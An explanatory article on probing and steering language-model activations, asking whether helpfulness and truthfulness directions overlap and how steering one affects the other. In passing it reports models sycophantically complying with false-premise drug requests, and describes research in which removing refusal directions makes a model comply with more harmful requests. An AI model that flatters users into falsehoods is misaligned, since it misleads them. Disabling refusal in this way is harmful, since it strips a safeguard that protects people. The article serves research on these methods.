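# Helpfulness and truthfulness in language models: whether they share an activation subspace and can be steered together

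## What do helpfulness and truthfulness mean inside a language model?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Some properties of a text, apparently including its truth, correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. Researchers can use the activations to estimate whether a statement is true, and can change what the model writes by adding the truth direction to the activations as it runs. The same technique works for other properties. Researchers can therefore ask whether the directions for helping the user and getting the facts right coincide, oppose each other or are unrelated, and what happens when they add both.

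Any answer depends on what a study means by "helpful" and "truthful", and studies mean several things.

### Reading and changing activations

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, has 32 layers, and at each layer every token has a vector of 4,096 numbers. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it back. Part of the computation happens in attention heads, which work in parallel to move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head has its own short activation vector. Some studies use the full vector at a layer, while others use single heads.

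Researchers usually read a property from a model's activations with a linear probe. They run many true and false statements through the model, store the activation at the last token of each, and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds the results, and a high total means "true". The weights form a direction in activation space. A simpler method, difference in means, finds a direction by subtracting the average activation for the false statements from the average for the true ones.

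Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction, called the steering vector, to its activations. At each token the model generates, the researcher replaces the activation x with x + αv, where v is the steering vector and the number α sets the strength.

As a toy example, suppose each activation has only two numbers. Two true statements give (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two false ones give (1, 1) and (3, 3). The true statements average (4, 2) and the false ones (2, 2), so the difference in means is v = (2, 0). Adding v to the first false statement's activation moves it from (1, 1) to (3, 1), which matches the first true statement. With α = 3, it moves to (7, 1), far from anything the model normally computes. This is one reason strong steering can damage a model's output.

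The direction v is a mediocre detector, though, because the first number is 3 for both a true statement and a false one. The direction (1, −1), which subtracts the second number from the first, does far better, scoring 2 for both true statements and 0 for both false ones. But steering (1, 1) along it gives (2, 0), which the probe scores as true although no true statement lies there.

Real models behave in much the same way. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that steering with the difference in means brings negative examples closest, on average, to their positive counterparts. In their multiple-choice tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, it also beat a classifier's direction on all seven behaviours, including refusal (90% to 80%). Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a series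 of directions ranging from a statistically optimal detector to the difference in means. They used three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and held constant how much the steering disturbed predictions on unrelated text. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best directions for steering were closer to the difference in means than the best directions for probing were. This was true in 59 of 60 cases when they repeated the comparison across layers. They calculated their detectors from a formula, so the result does not strictly cover probes trained in the ordinary way. Still, an accurate probe is evidence that the information is present, and only weak evidence that steering along its direction will make answers truer.

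Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) write in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that it is unclear why steering works. The leading candidate explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, according to which training leads a model to represent concepts along straight lines.

### Truthfulness and honesty

*Truthful AI* (2021) defines a truthful system as one that mostly avoids stating falsehoods, and an honest system as one that asserts only what it believes. A model that believes a myth and repeats it is therefore honest but wrong. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) gives the example of a model that believes the Great Wall of China was built mainly for symbolic purposes. If the model says so, it is honest because its statement matches its belief. The benchmark judges accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the facts. "Belief"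 here means what the model answers consistently.

The distinction between truthfulness and honesty matters for directions because people usually label the statements in these datasets true or false by checking them against the world. The labels don't show what the model itself represents as true. The resulting direction is therefore one for truthfulness, although many papers call it "honesty". Whether it also tracks honesty is a separate question.

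### Three measurements under one word

"Helpfulness" is a looser term. Some studies use a rating, from a human or a model acting as judge, of how well an answer serves the request. Others measure agreement with the user. Researchers call excessive agreement sycophancy, and *Helpful, harmless, honest?* describes it as a possible by-product of helpfulness "taken to the extreme", since a model seems more helpful when it assumes that the user is right. A third group of studies measures willingness to answer, whose opposite is refusal, or over-refusal if the request was harmless.

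Helpfulness and truthfulness can conflict in a single request. Suppose a user writes: "Tylenol turns out to have dangerous side effects. Write a notice telling my patients to take acetaminophen instead." Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen, so the notice would tell patients to switch to the same drug.

| Reply | Agrees with the user | Willing to answer | Truthful | Likely helpfulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
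| Writes the notice | Yes | Yes | No | High if the rater misses the error, low otherwise |
| "I can't help with that." | No | No | Yes | Low |
| "You're right that acetaminophen is safer, but I can't write medical notices." | Yes | No | No | Low |
| Explains that the two are one drug and offers a notice about other painkillers | No | Yes | Yes | High |

No measure of helpfulness in the table matches the truth column. Steering along a direction derived from agreement would push the model towards the first and third replies, while steering along one derived from willingness would push it towards the first and fourth. The rating comes closest to truth, but only to the extent that the rater knows pharmacology.

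In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five frontier models prompts that misrepresented the relationship between equivalent drugs. The models complied in up to 100% of cases. They had the knowledge to recognise the requests as illogical, so ignorance is a poor explanation of the failure. Prompts that permitted rejection and stressed factual recall increased rejection rates, as did fine-tuning, and the best results were near-perfect.

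Loaded questions create a similar conflict. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking how immigration has harmed the job market. A model that aims only to help may accept the premise that it has, while one that aims only to avoid bias may decline to answer.

### TruthfulQA and HelpSteer2

Two datasets supply the examples for much of this research. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, from health and law to superstition, each of which invites a popular misconception. For example, a model that has learned to predict web text is liable to answer "seven years of bad luck" when asked what happens if you smash a mirror. They tested candidate questions on GPT-3, which was OpenAI's largest model at the time, and discarded those it consistently answered correctly.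 This left 437 questions, and they added 380 more without testing them on the model.

Truth here means literal truth about the real world, so a claim that holds only within a tradition, such as one about the character of Libras, counts as false. An answer is truthful if it avoids asserting a false statement. "I have no comment" therefore earns the full truth score of 1.0 on the mirror question, as does the tautology "You smash a mirror." A model that answered "No comment" to all 817 questions would count as perfectly truthful.

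Lin and colleagues saw this consequence and separately scored informativeness, which is how far an answer reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. "I have no comment" scores 0.1 if the question has an answer and 1.0 if nobody could answer it, as with the winner of the 2032 presidential election. The tautology scores 0. They liken truthfulness to precision, since it penalises false assertions, and informativeness to recall, since it penalises omissions.

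The human participant gave true answers 94% of the time and answers that were both true and informative 87% of the time. The best GPT-3 set-up scored 58% and 21%, so nearly two thirds of its true answers were uninformative. Its prompt included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) is the main source of helpfulness ratings. NVIDIA released the dataset to train reward models, which predict how people will judge an answer. It contains two answers to each of 10,681 prompts, most of which come from conversations that ChatGPT users shared voluntarily. At least three annotators scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

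Helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.943 with correctness, compared with 0.498 for coherence, 0.181 for complexity and 0.060 for verbosity. Wang and colleagues suggest that once nearly all answers are coherent, factual correctness determines how helpful they are. The rating scale probably contributes too, because its guidelines count completeness as part of correctness, so an answer loses points for leaving part of the task undone. Helpfulness and correctness share about 89% of their variance (the square of 0.943), which leaves few examples for learning a direction for helpfulness that is distinct from correctness.

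Some replies are rated higher for correctness than for helpfulness. In one example from the guidelines, the prompt includes a paragraph about a song and a question that must be answered yes or no: does the paragraph contain religious comments? The reply "No" gets 4 for both helpfulness and correctness. A full sentence with the same content also gets 4 for correctness, but 3 for helpfulness.

The guidelines also separate rated helpfulness from the other two meanings. Annotators had a checkbox for answers that fail to address a false premise, which works against rewarding mere agreement. They also had to rate an answer that declines for lack of internet access above one that makes up facts, so willingness alone does not raise the rating. However, the team discarded about half of all annotations during quality control and dropped prompts on which the annotators' helpfulness scores stayed far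 apart, so the data contain few cases where people disagree about what helps.

### Inference-Time Intervention and its trade-off

Steering research first addressed the tension between the two goals in *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023). The paper studied LLaMA-7B, an early open-weight model from Meta. On TruthfulQA, probes on the model's activations separated true from false answers with about 40 percentage points higher accuracy than the model's own answers achieved. The paper's method is meant to close this gap.

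They joined each question to its true and false reference answers, which gave 5,918 labelled pairs, and stored every attention head's activation at the last token. Then they trained one probe per head on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Many heads did no better than chance. The best, the 18th head in the 14th layer, reached 83.3%. They ranked the heads by this accuracy, selected the top K and left the others alone. In each selected head they replaced the activation z with

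z + α · σ · θ

at every generated token. Here θ is the head's truthful direction, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along θ, and α is the strength. The factor σ is needed because heads work on different scales, as *COMPASS* (2026), which reuses the recipe for problem-solving, explains. With α = 15, a head whose σ is 0.1 moves by 1.5 and a head whose σ is 0.4 moves by 6, and both have moved fifteen standard deviations.

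Li and colleagues had no theory for the best settings, so they swept over values and chose K = 48 and α = 15. They also compared ways of finding the direction θ, and difference in means worked best. It raised LLaMA-7B's combined score for truth and informativeness from 30.5% to 42.3%, while the probe's own direction reached 34.8% and a random one 31.2%. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this as the earliest sign that the best directions for reading and for steering differ.

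Alpaca and Vicuna, the other two models in the main results, are versions of LLaMA-7B that other groups had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | True (%), before and after | True × informative (%), before and after | Implied informative (%), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 → 49.1 | 30.5 → 43.5 | 97 → 89 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 → 66.6 | 32.5 → 65.1 | 99 → 98 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6 | 51.5 → 74.0 | 93 → 84 |

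The last column is the combined score divided by the truth score, so it is exact only if the combined score is the product of the two averages. The LLaMA-7B row also rests on far fewer training questions than the other two. With those caveats, steering doubled Alpaca's truth score with almost no loss of informativeness, but made Vicuna's answers noticeably less informative. Putting solved TruthfulQA examples into LLaMA-7B's prompt also raised its combined score, to 49.5% without steering and 51.4% with it.

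As Li and colleagues increased the steering strength α, the combined score rose and then fell, while the number of "I have no comment" replies grew. They called this a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness, and advised users to raise α if they mainly wanted to avoid false answers and to lower it if they also wanted help. They used "helpfulness" to mean informativeness, which is close to willingness to answer. They did not collect ratings of usefulness or test agreement with users.

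Their examples include both kinds of improvement. When asked which cuisine everyone considers the best, the unsteered model named French cuisine, while the steered model answered that no single cuisine is universally considered the best. When asked which dessert all humans agree is the healthiest and most delicious, the unsteered model chose chocolate, while the steered model replied "I have no comment." Both count as a change from false to true, but only the cuisine answer gives the user any information.

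The set-up made it easy for the model to avoid answering. The prompt before every question instructed it to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, and the unsteered model already did so on some questions. The benchmark also lists this reply among its correct answers. The average activation for "true" answers therefore probably includes some abstentions, and a direction built from that average may point partly towards abstaining.

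Evasion cannot explain all of the gain, however. The same directions also improved scores on tests that compare the probabilities of fixed answers, where a model has little opportunity to evade the question. LLaMA-7B went from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on the trivia set TriviaQA, with no retuning for either. Alpaca rose from 27.8% to 31.9% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. These gains are far smaller than the 34 points that Alpaca gained in free-form truthfulness.

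More recent evidence also suggests that abstention is easier to produce than a correct answer. Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models along a direction for "unknown" on PopQA, a set of factual questions. On questions a model had answered wrongly, abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points if its answers had varied across repeated samples, but by only 2 to 5 if they had been consistent. Steering rarely turned an error into a correct answer, even when the model had produced the correct answer in another sample. The comparison with Li and colleagues is indirect because they used a different direction.

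Researchers still compare new methods with Inference-Time Intervention, as *IDEEA* (2026) does on TruthfulQA. But the original experiment cannot show whether helpfulness and truthfulness share a direction, because Li and colleagues built a direction only for truth. They measured helpfulness only by scoring the output, and strong steering would lower that score whether the two directions were opposed, overlapping or unrelated. Testing whether they share a direction requires extracting one for each property from the same model and measuring the angle between them, as *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) does for pairs of values on the attention heads they share.

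## How can one tell whether two directions overlap, and when does overlap cause interference?

The angle between a truth direction and a helpfulness direction is easy to compute but harder to interpret. Steering along one direction can leave the other property unchanged even when the two directions are close together, and can change it even when they are at right angles. Researchers therefore also test whether a probe for one property works on the other, whether one property survives when the other is removed, and how steering one affects the other.

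### Cosine similarity and what to compare it with

Cosine similarity is the most common measure of overlap. For two directions u and v it is

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

where u · v multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results, and |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 if the directions coincide, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite.

Unrelated directions rarely have a cosine of exactly 0. For random directions in d dimensions, the cosine averages 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. In an attention head with 128 dimensions, this is 0.088, so the angle between two directions has a standard deviation of about 5° around 90°. In a full layer with 4,096 dimensions, it is 0.016, or about 1°. A cosine of 0.18 is therefore hard to tell from chance in a single head, but in a full layer it is more than eleven standard deviations from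 0. Searching many heads makes chance overlaps more likely. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and random directions would have a cosine above 0.18 or below −0.18 in about 40 of them.

This baseline assumes that a direction is equally likely to point anywhere, but activations vary more in some directions than in others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that the activations collected from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had fewer than 100 effective dimensions, in a space of 8,192. If the extracted directions stay within those dimensions, chance cosines have a spread of about 0.1 instead of 0.011, and a cosine of 0.1 is very weak evidence that two directions are related. Shuffling the labels and extracting the directions again gives a safer baseline, because the shuffled directions come from the same activations.

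The top of the cosine scale also needs a reference point, because researchers estimate directions from limited data and two estimates of the same direction will not have a cosine of 1. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of emotion in a speech model, measured this by estimating each emotion's direction twice, from separate halves of a group of ten speakers. The two estimates for anger had a cosine of only 0.65, barely higher than the 0.60 between anger and surprise. If the estimates for surprise are equally noisy, dividing 0.60 by 0.65 suggests that the true cosine between anger and surprise is about 0.92. Sadness was much more distinct, and the cosine between its two estimates was 0.58 higher than its cosine with the nearest other emotion.

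In the same experiment, when all the directions came from the same ten speakers, the shared voices accounted for roughly a third of the apparent similarity between emotions. Truthfulness and helpfulness directions could likewise look more similar than they are if they come from the same prompts or from answers in the same format.

Another check is whether a single direction describes the examples at all. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares each example pair's activation difference with the steering vector, which is the average of those differences. A low mean cosine indicates that the differences vary in direction and that the average fits few of them well.

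A more basic reason for caution is that the training objective does not determine the angles between activations. The model's predictions depend only on the dot product of the last activation with each possible token's vector. If one multiplied the second number in every activation by ten and divided the second number in every token vector by ten, the predictions would stay the same, but the cosine between the activations (1, 0) and (1, 1) would fall from 0.71 to 0.10. However, *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in a simplified model of next-token prediction, gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends to place independent concepts nearly at right angles even though the objective does not require it. The paper also confirms some of the theory's predictions on LLaMA-2. Ordinary angles are therefore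 informative, but their meaning depends on how training went.

Orthogonal directions can also carry the same information. Suppose a model's activations are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but the activations' components along them are always equal. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) makes this point about image classifiers, whose predictions can be statistically related to a concept even when the concept's direction is orthogonal to the classifier's.

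The Mahalanobis cosine addresses this by weighting the comparison by how the activations vary:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the activation varies and how it varies with the others. The result equals the correlation between the scores that probes u and v assign to the same examples. In the example above, the result is 1, whereas the ordinary cosine is 0.

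### Probe transfer, removal and subspaces

A probe transfers if it detects a property other than the one it was trained on. Researchers usually measure transfer by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and one well below 0.5 suggests that the probe detects the second property with the sign reversed.

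Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, tested how well the Mahalanobis and ordinary cosines predict probe transfer. They used three models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and 24 datasets covering truthfulness, gender classification and general language tasks. The Mahalanobis cosine accounted for at least 93% of the variation in AUROC in every setting. The ordinary cosine accounted for 44% on the truthfulness datasets in the largest model and 6% on the general language tasks. However, the Mahalanobis cosine requires labelled examples of the second property, and the share of variation it accounted for fell from 98% to 79% with difference-in-means directions, which many steering studies use. These results also concern only probes, not the effects of steering.

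Good transfer between probes is weak evidence of a shared direction if the labels are correlated. Helpfulness and correctness ratings in HelpSteer2 are so closely correlated that a probe for one would detect the other even if the model represented them entirely separately. A fair test needs answers that are helpful but false, and answers that are true but unhelpful. Poor transfer does not prove that the directions are separate either. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found that probes trained on one kind of truth could fail on another, although a probe trained on all kinds worked on all of them.

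A removal test measures how well a probe can detect one property after the other has been erased. The researcher subtracts each activation's component along the truth direction, then trains a new helpfulness probe on the remainder. If the new probe does no better than chance, all the information about helpfulness that a linear probe could use lay along the truth direction.

How much information about truth is removed depends on the direction chosen. In the earlier toy example, the true statements were at (3, 1) and (5, 3) and the false ones at (1, 1) and (3, 3). Removing the difference in means leaves only the second number, which is 1 and 3 in both groups, so no probe can separate them. The more accurate detector, (1, −1), is a worse choice for removal. Removing it leaves the sum of the two numbers unchanged, at 4 and 8 for the true statements and 2 and 6 for the false ones, so some information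 survives. Iterative nullspace projection addresses this by training a probe, removing its direction, training another on the remainder and repeating. LEACE removes everything a linear probe could use in a single step. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues used both methods to sort truth directions by how many kinds of statement they cover.

Repeated removal yields several directions for one property, and these span a subspace. Researchers compare two subspaces by their principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors orthogonal to those already chosen, and there are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. The cosines of these angles are the singular values of AᵀB, where the columns of A and B are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces.

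The smallest principal angle alone is easy to misread. Two planes through the same point in three-dimensional space always share a line, so their smallest angle is 0° even when the planes are perpendicular. Chance also matters more for subspaces than for single directions, because the smallest angle comes from the closest pair among many possible vectors. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 128-dimensional head typically have a smallest angle of around 60°, so an angle of that size is not evidence of shared structure.

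### From overlap to interference

Cross-steering measures interference directly by steering for one property and scoring the output on another. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of this kind, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They used three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and a list of 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and conciseness, and could steer 47 to 52 of them in each model. They steered each steerable behaviour at five strengths on 96 prompts, had another model score the answers from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours, and calculated how fast each score changed with steering strength.

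Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of strengths. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007. Much of this interference came from one trade-off, between elaborate and terse answers, which accounted for about 64% of the variance in effects.

Cosine similarity predicted these effects poorly. The ordinary cosine between steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variance, and the best of five alternative measures explained 23%. One reason is that cosine gives each pair of vectors a single value, but steering with one can have the opposite effect from steering with the other. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In the smallest model, for example, steering for thoroughness increased uncertainty disclosure, while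 steering for uncertainty disclosure reduced thoroughness.

A simple model explains how this can happen. Let s_B(x) be the score for property B when the model's activation is x. The gradient g_B is the vector that shows how fast the score rises as each number in x increases. For a small steering strength α,

change in s_B ≈ α (g_B · v_A)

where v_A is the steering vector for property A. Steering for A therefore harms B if v_A points against B's gradient, helps B if it points along it, and does nothing if the two are orthogonal. The angle between the steering vectors does not appear in the formula, and neither does the angle between the probes.

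Suppose the steering vectors for A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the gradients are g_A = (1, −0.5) and g_B = (0.5, 1). Steering for A by one unit raises A by 1 and B by 0.5. Steering for B by one unit raises B by 1 but lowers A by 0.5. Each steering vector affects the other property even though the two vectors are orthogonal.

Gradients differ from probe directions partly because later layers keep processing the activation. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and a probe at a later layer reads a property from the second number alone. An intervening layer adds the first number to the second, so an activation of (2, 1) becomes (2, 3) and the probe reads 3. If a researcher sets the first number to 0 before that layer, the activation stays at (0, 1) and the probe reads 1. The change was orthogonal to the probe's direction, (0, 1), but still altered its reading, because the gradient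 of the reading at the earlier layer is (1, 1).

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, observed this in a real model. They took the difference-in-means direction for refusal and used optimisation to find another refusal direction exactly orthogonal to it. Then they ran 128 harmful requests through Gemma 2 2B, removing one direction from the activations and tracking the cosine between the activations and the other direction. Because the two are orthogonal, removing one doesn't change the component along the other at that layer. But in later layers, removing either direction weakened the other.

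They therefore proposed a stricter standard called representational independence. Directions r and v meet it if, at every layer under study,

cos(x, r) = cos(x without v, r) and cos(x, v) = cos(x without r, v)

where "x without v" is the activation that results from removing v at that layer and at all earlier ones. By adding a penalty for violations to the optimisation, they found several refusal directions that came close to meeting this standard. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions at once made the model comply with more harmful requests, which suggests that they control partly separate mechanisms. The definition covers removing directions, whereas most attempts to improve truthfulness add them. It also concerns activations and not the answers themselves, so a pair of directions could meet it and still interfere when a researcher steers with them.

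Subtracting one steering vector's overlap with another does not reliably prevent interference. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) found that steering for one behaviour could trigger another, even after the component of the steering vector along the second behaviour's direction was removed at each layer. The second behaviour still appeared at rates as high as 80%, so the two extracted directions did not capture everything that linked the behaviours.

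Ong and colleagues tried to account for later layers by learning, from ordinary text alone, a matrix W that predicts activations at a later layer from those at the steering layer. Their forecast for the effect of steering vector v on a behaviour with probe r is r · (Wv), which equals (Wᵀr) · v, so Wᵀr takes the place of the gradient in the simple model. For behaviours they had not used in fitting, the forecast's rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the cosine and 0.25 to 0.34 for the probe without W. The forecast got the sign right for 68% to 78% of the effects it predicted to be largest, while always guessing the more common sign would have been right for 50% to 58%.

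These results support the model but leave most of the variation unexplained. Repeating the measurements on separate prompts gave correlations of 0.83 to 0.91, so noise is not the main reason. Replacing Wv with the actual shift in activations after steering barely improved the predictions, which suggests that the error comes mainly from the probes. The scores also warrant some caution, because human raters reproduced the judge model's ordering on only four of fifteen prominent behaviours.

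### A worked example

In the simplest case, the steering vector for each property has length 1 and is also the gradient of that property's score. The cosine c between the two vectors then determines how much they overlap and how steering along one changes the other property's score.

| Cosine c | Angle | Change in B from one unit of steering for A | Length of A's vector after removing its overlap with B | Gain in each from one unit of steering midway between them |
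|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 80° | +0.18 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| 0.44 | 64° | +0.44 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| −0.5 | 120° | −0.50 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

The third column is the spill from A onto B, which equals the cosine, c. Orthogonalising, one of the methods for steering several properties at once, replaces v_A with v_A − c·v_B. The resulting vector has length √(1 − c²) and no longer affects B. When rescaled to length 1, it raises A by √(1 − c²) instead of by 1.

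Making the steering vector for A orthogonal to B protects B and removes little of the effect on A, because the loss depends on the square of the cosine. With a cosine of −0.5, the original vector would lower B by half a unit for each unit it raises A, while the orthogonal vector leaves B unchanged and keeps 87% of the effect on A. When the cosine is positive, steering for A also improves B, and orthogonalising removes that improvement. At a cosine of 0.44, it also removes 10% of the effect on A. Overlap is harmful only when the cosine is negative or when someone wants to raise one property without changing the other.

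*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) extends this arithmetic to any number of directions by collecting their inner products in a table called the Gram matrix. The researchers extracted directions from Llama-3.1-8B for four values, including accuracy, in discussions of climate change. Directions found by contrasting answers with and without an emphasis on a value had cosines of 0.70 to 0.85 with one another. According to the matrix, steering for one value by one unit should raise the others by 0.70 to 0.85.

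Pan and colleagues' behavioural results fit this prediction poorly. On Llama-3.2-3B, whose contrast directions overlapped even more by their measure, judges compared steered answers with unsteered ones. The steered answer put more emphasis on the intended value 55.2% of the time and more on the other values 49.4% of the time, where 50% means no change. Steering therefore had almost no average effect on the other values in the text, despite the large overlap between the vectors. The matrix shows how far the activation moves along each direction, which equals the change in behaviour only if each direction is also the gradient of its own score. Pan and colleagues tried to estimate the behavioural responses directly, but could not use the estimates because they varied across questions by almost twelve times their average.

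### When both properties could improve

If two gradients are not exactly opposite, some small change to the activation improves both scores. One such change is a step along g_A + g_B, the sum of the gradients after each is scaled to length 1. This changes each score at a rate proportional to 1 + c, which is positive unless c is −1. The last column of the table shows the result per unit of steering. At a cosine of −0.5, each score improves half as much as it would from steering for it alone, and at −0.9 it improves 0.22 times as much.

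So a negative cosine between helpfulness and truthfulness would not by itself prove that a model must trade one for the other. However, the guarantee is weak because it covers only very small steps along exact gradients.

Researchers can only estimate the gradients. At a cosine of −0.9, the direction midway between the gradients is 77° from each, so an error of 13° towards one of them stops the other property from improving, and a larger error makes it worse. At a cosine of 0.18, the error would have to reach 50° to have the same effect. Random errors do less damage than these figures suggest, because in a space with thousands of dimensions they are mostly nearly perpendicular to both gradients and only make the step less effective. Systematic errors do more damage. If the examples used for helpfulness are mainly confident answers, the estimated direction will lean towards confidence however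 many examples there are. The gradients also vary from prompt to prompt, so a direction that improves both scores on average may worsen one of them on many individual questions.

Finite steps create another problem because scores do not rise in straight lines. A slightly better approximation for a step of size α is

change in score ≈ α (g · v) − ½hα²

where h measures how quickly the score curves downwards. With h = 0.1 and g · v = 1, the gain peaks at α = 10. If the gradients conflict so strongly that g · v is only 0.22, it peaks at α = 2.2 and is gone by 4.4. A direction that improves both properties may therefore stop doing so before the steering is strong enough to have a noticeable effect.

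Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) derived a trade-off of this kind in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*. They measured alignment as the probability of a desirable answer minus the probability of an undesirable one, so it runs from −1 to 1. They measured "helpfulness" as the probability of answering a question correctly, which is closer to what most studies call truthfulness.

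For alignment, they assumed that steering shifts the final activation in a direction that separates desirable from undesirable answers. They then proved that

alignment ≥ tanh(aα + arctanh B₀)

where B₀ is the alignment without steering and a is a constant that depends on the model and on how well the shift separates the answers. The function tanh rises in a nearly straight line and levels off at 1, so alignment grows roughly in proportion to the steering strength until it approaches its maximum.

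For correctness, they assumed that the shift is random with respect to the right and wrong answers, because the question has nothing to do with the behaviour being steered. It might seem that random changes would cancel out. They do not, because a model's probabilities are proportional to exponentials. Suppose two wrong answers start with a weight of 1 each, and steering changes their scores by +0.5 and −0.5. Their weights become 1.65 and 0.61, which add up to 2.26 instead of 2. Doubling the changes to +1 and −1 raises the total to 3.09, so the increase is about four times as large. Wrong answers gain weight with the square of the steering strength. This leads to the bound

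probability correct ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) · k · (1 + b²α²/2))

where P₀ is the probability without steering, b measures how much noise the steering adds and k, which is at most 1, reflects how tight the bound is. The table below gives both bounds for made-up but plausible values (a = 0.5, b = 0.4, k = 1).

| Steering strength α | Alignment at least | Probability correct at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.80 |
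| 1 | −0.05 | 0.79 |
| 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

Weak steering improves alignment a lot with little loss of correctness, while strong steering greatly reduces correctness for little gain in alignment. Wolf and colleagues conclude that moderate steering can be worthwhile.

They tested this on Llama 2 13B, steering the pretrained version away from harmful and racist answers and the chat version towards them. With the same vectors applied, they measured the probability of correct answers to multiple-choice questions on subjects such as international law and medical genetics, and tested the model's coding. A strength of 2.5 was enough to turn the alignment score from negative to positive, with only a modest loss of correctness. The curves had the expected shapes, but their constants were fitted to the data, and the fitted values of a (0.5 to 3) were mostly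 well above the independent estimates (0.1 to 0.4).

The case for moderate steering rests on the measured curves rather than the proof. The proof only gives an upper bound on correctness. This shows that strong steering must reduce correctness, but not that weak steering is safe, since actual correctness could be far below the bound. The bound is also loose at small strengths, because k was at most 0.5 in the reported results.

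The assumption of randomness is a larger difficulty in applying the result to truthfulness and helpfulness. In the simple model, this assumption sets g · v to about zero for correctness, which leaves only the quadratic loss. That is reasonable when one steers against racism and asks the model about genetics. It is much less reasonable when one steers for truthfulness and measures whether answers help the user, because raters reward correct answers. Any real alignment or conflict between truthfulness and helpfulness would add a linear term, which would outweigh the quadratic one at low steering strengths.

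### Directions that detect and directions that control

The simple model also implies that a direction can be excellent for detecting a property but useless for changing it. Im and Li's and Sadeghi and Becker's comparisons of probing and steering also suggest this, and hallucination provides a more extreme case. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B questions about things that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. From the fifth layer on, a linear probe could perfectly separate these questions from ones about real things, but the model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about nonexistent things.

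A direction that detects invented names had a cosine of 0.12, an angle of about 83°, with a direction that makes the model refuse to answer. Across four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the cosine ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. A second detector, the difference between the mean activations for real and invented names, had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction. Steering along this second detector made the model invent more answers.

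The small positive cosine may only reflect words that the two directions have in common. For the main comparison, Galeone and colleagues built each direction from the model's output vectors for a short list of words, such as "Unfortunately" for detection and "cannot" for refusal. The lists share three words, "I", "The" and "It". If the vectors for different words were all orthogonal and equally long, those three words alone would produce a cosine of 0.11. This could also explain why the cosine hardly changes between models, or between Gemma before and after instruction tuning (0.1197 and 0.1200). The conclusion that detection and control are far from aligned still holds, because it requires only a cosine well below 1.

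Galeone and colleagues warn against using this cosine to predict whether a behaviour is steerable. They could switch Gemma's JSON output between two formats with complete success, even though the direction they used was nearly orthogonal to a detector built from activations. There is also no single detection direction to compare, because their two detectors for invented names both worked almost perfectly but had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other. They propose testing instead whether the direction that controls a behaviour can also detect it. The format direction detected the format with an AUROC of about 1, but the refusal direction reached only about 0.7 on invented names. These experiments used between 20 and 150 questions, and "control" meant making the model decline, not making it answer correctly.

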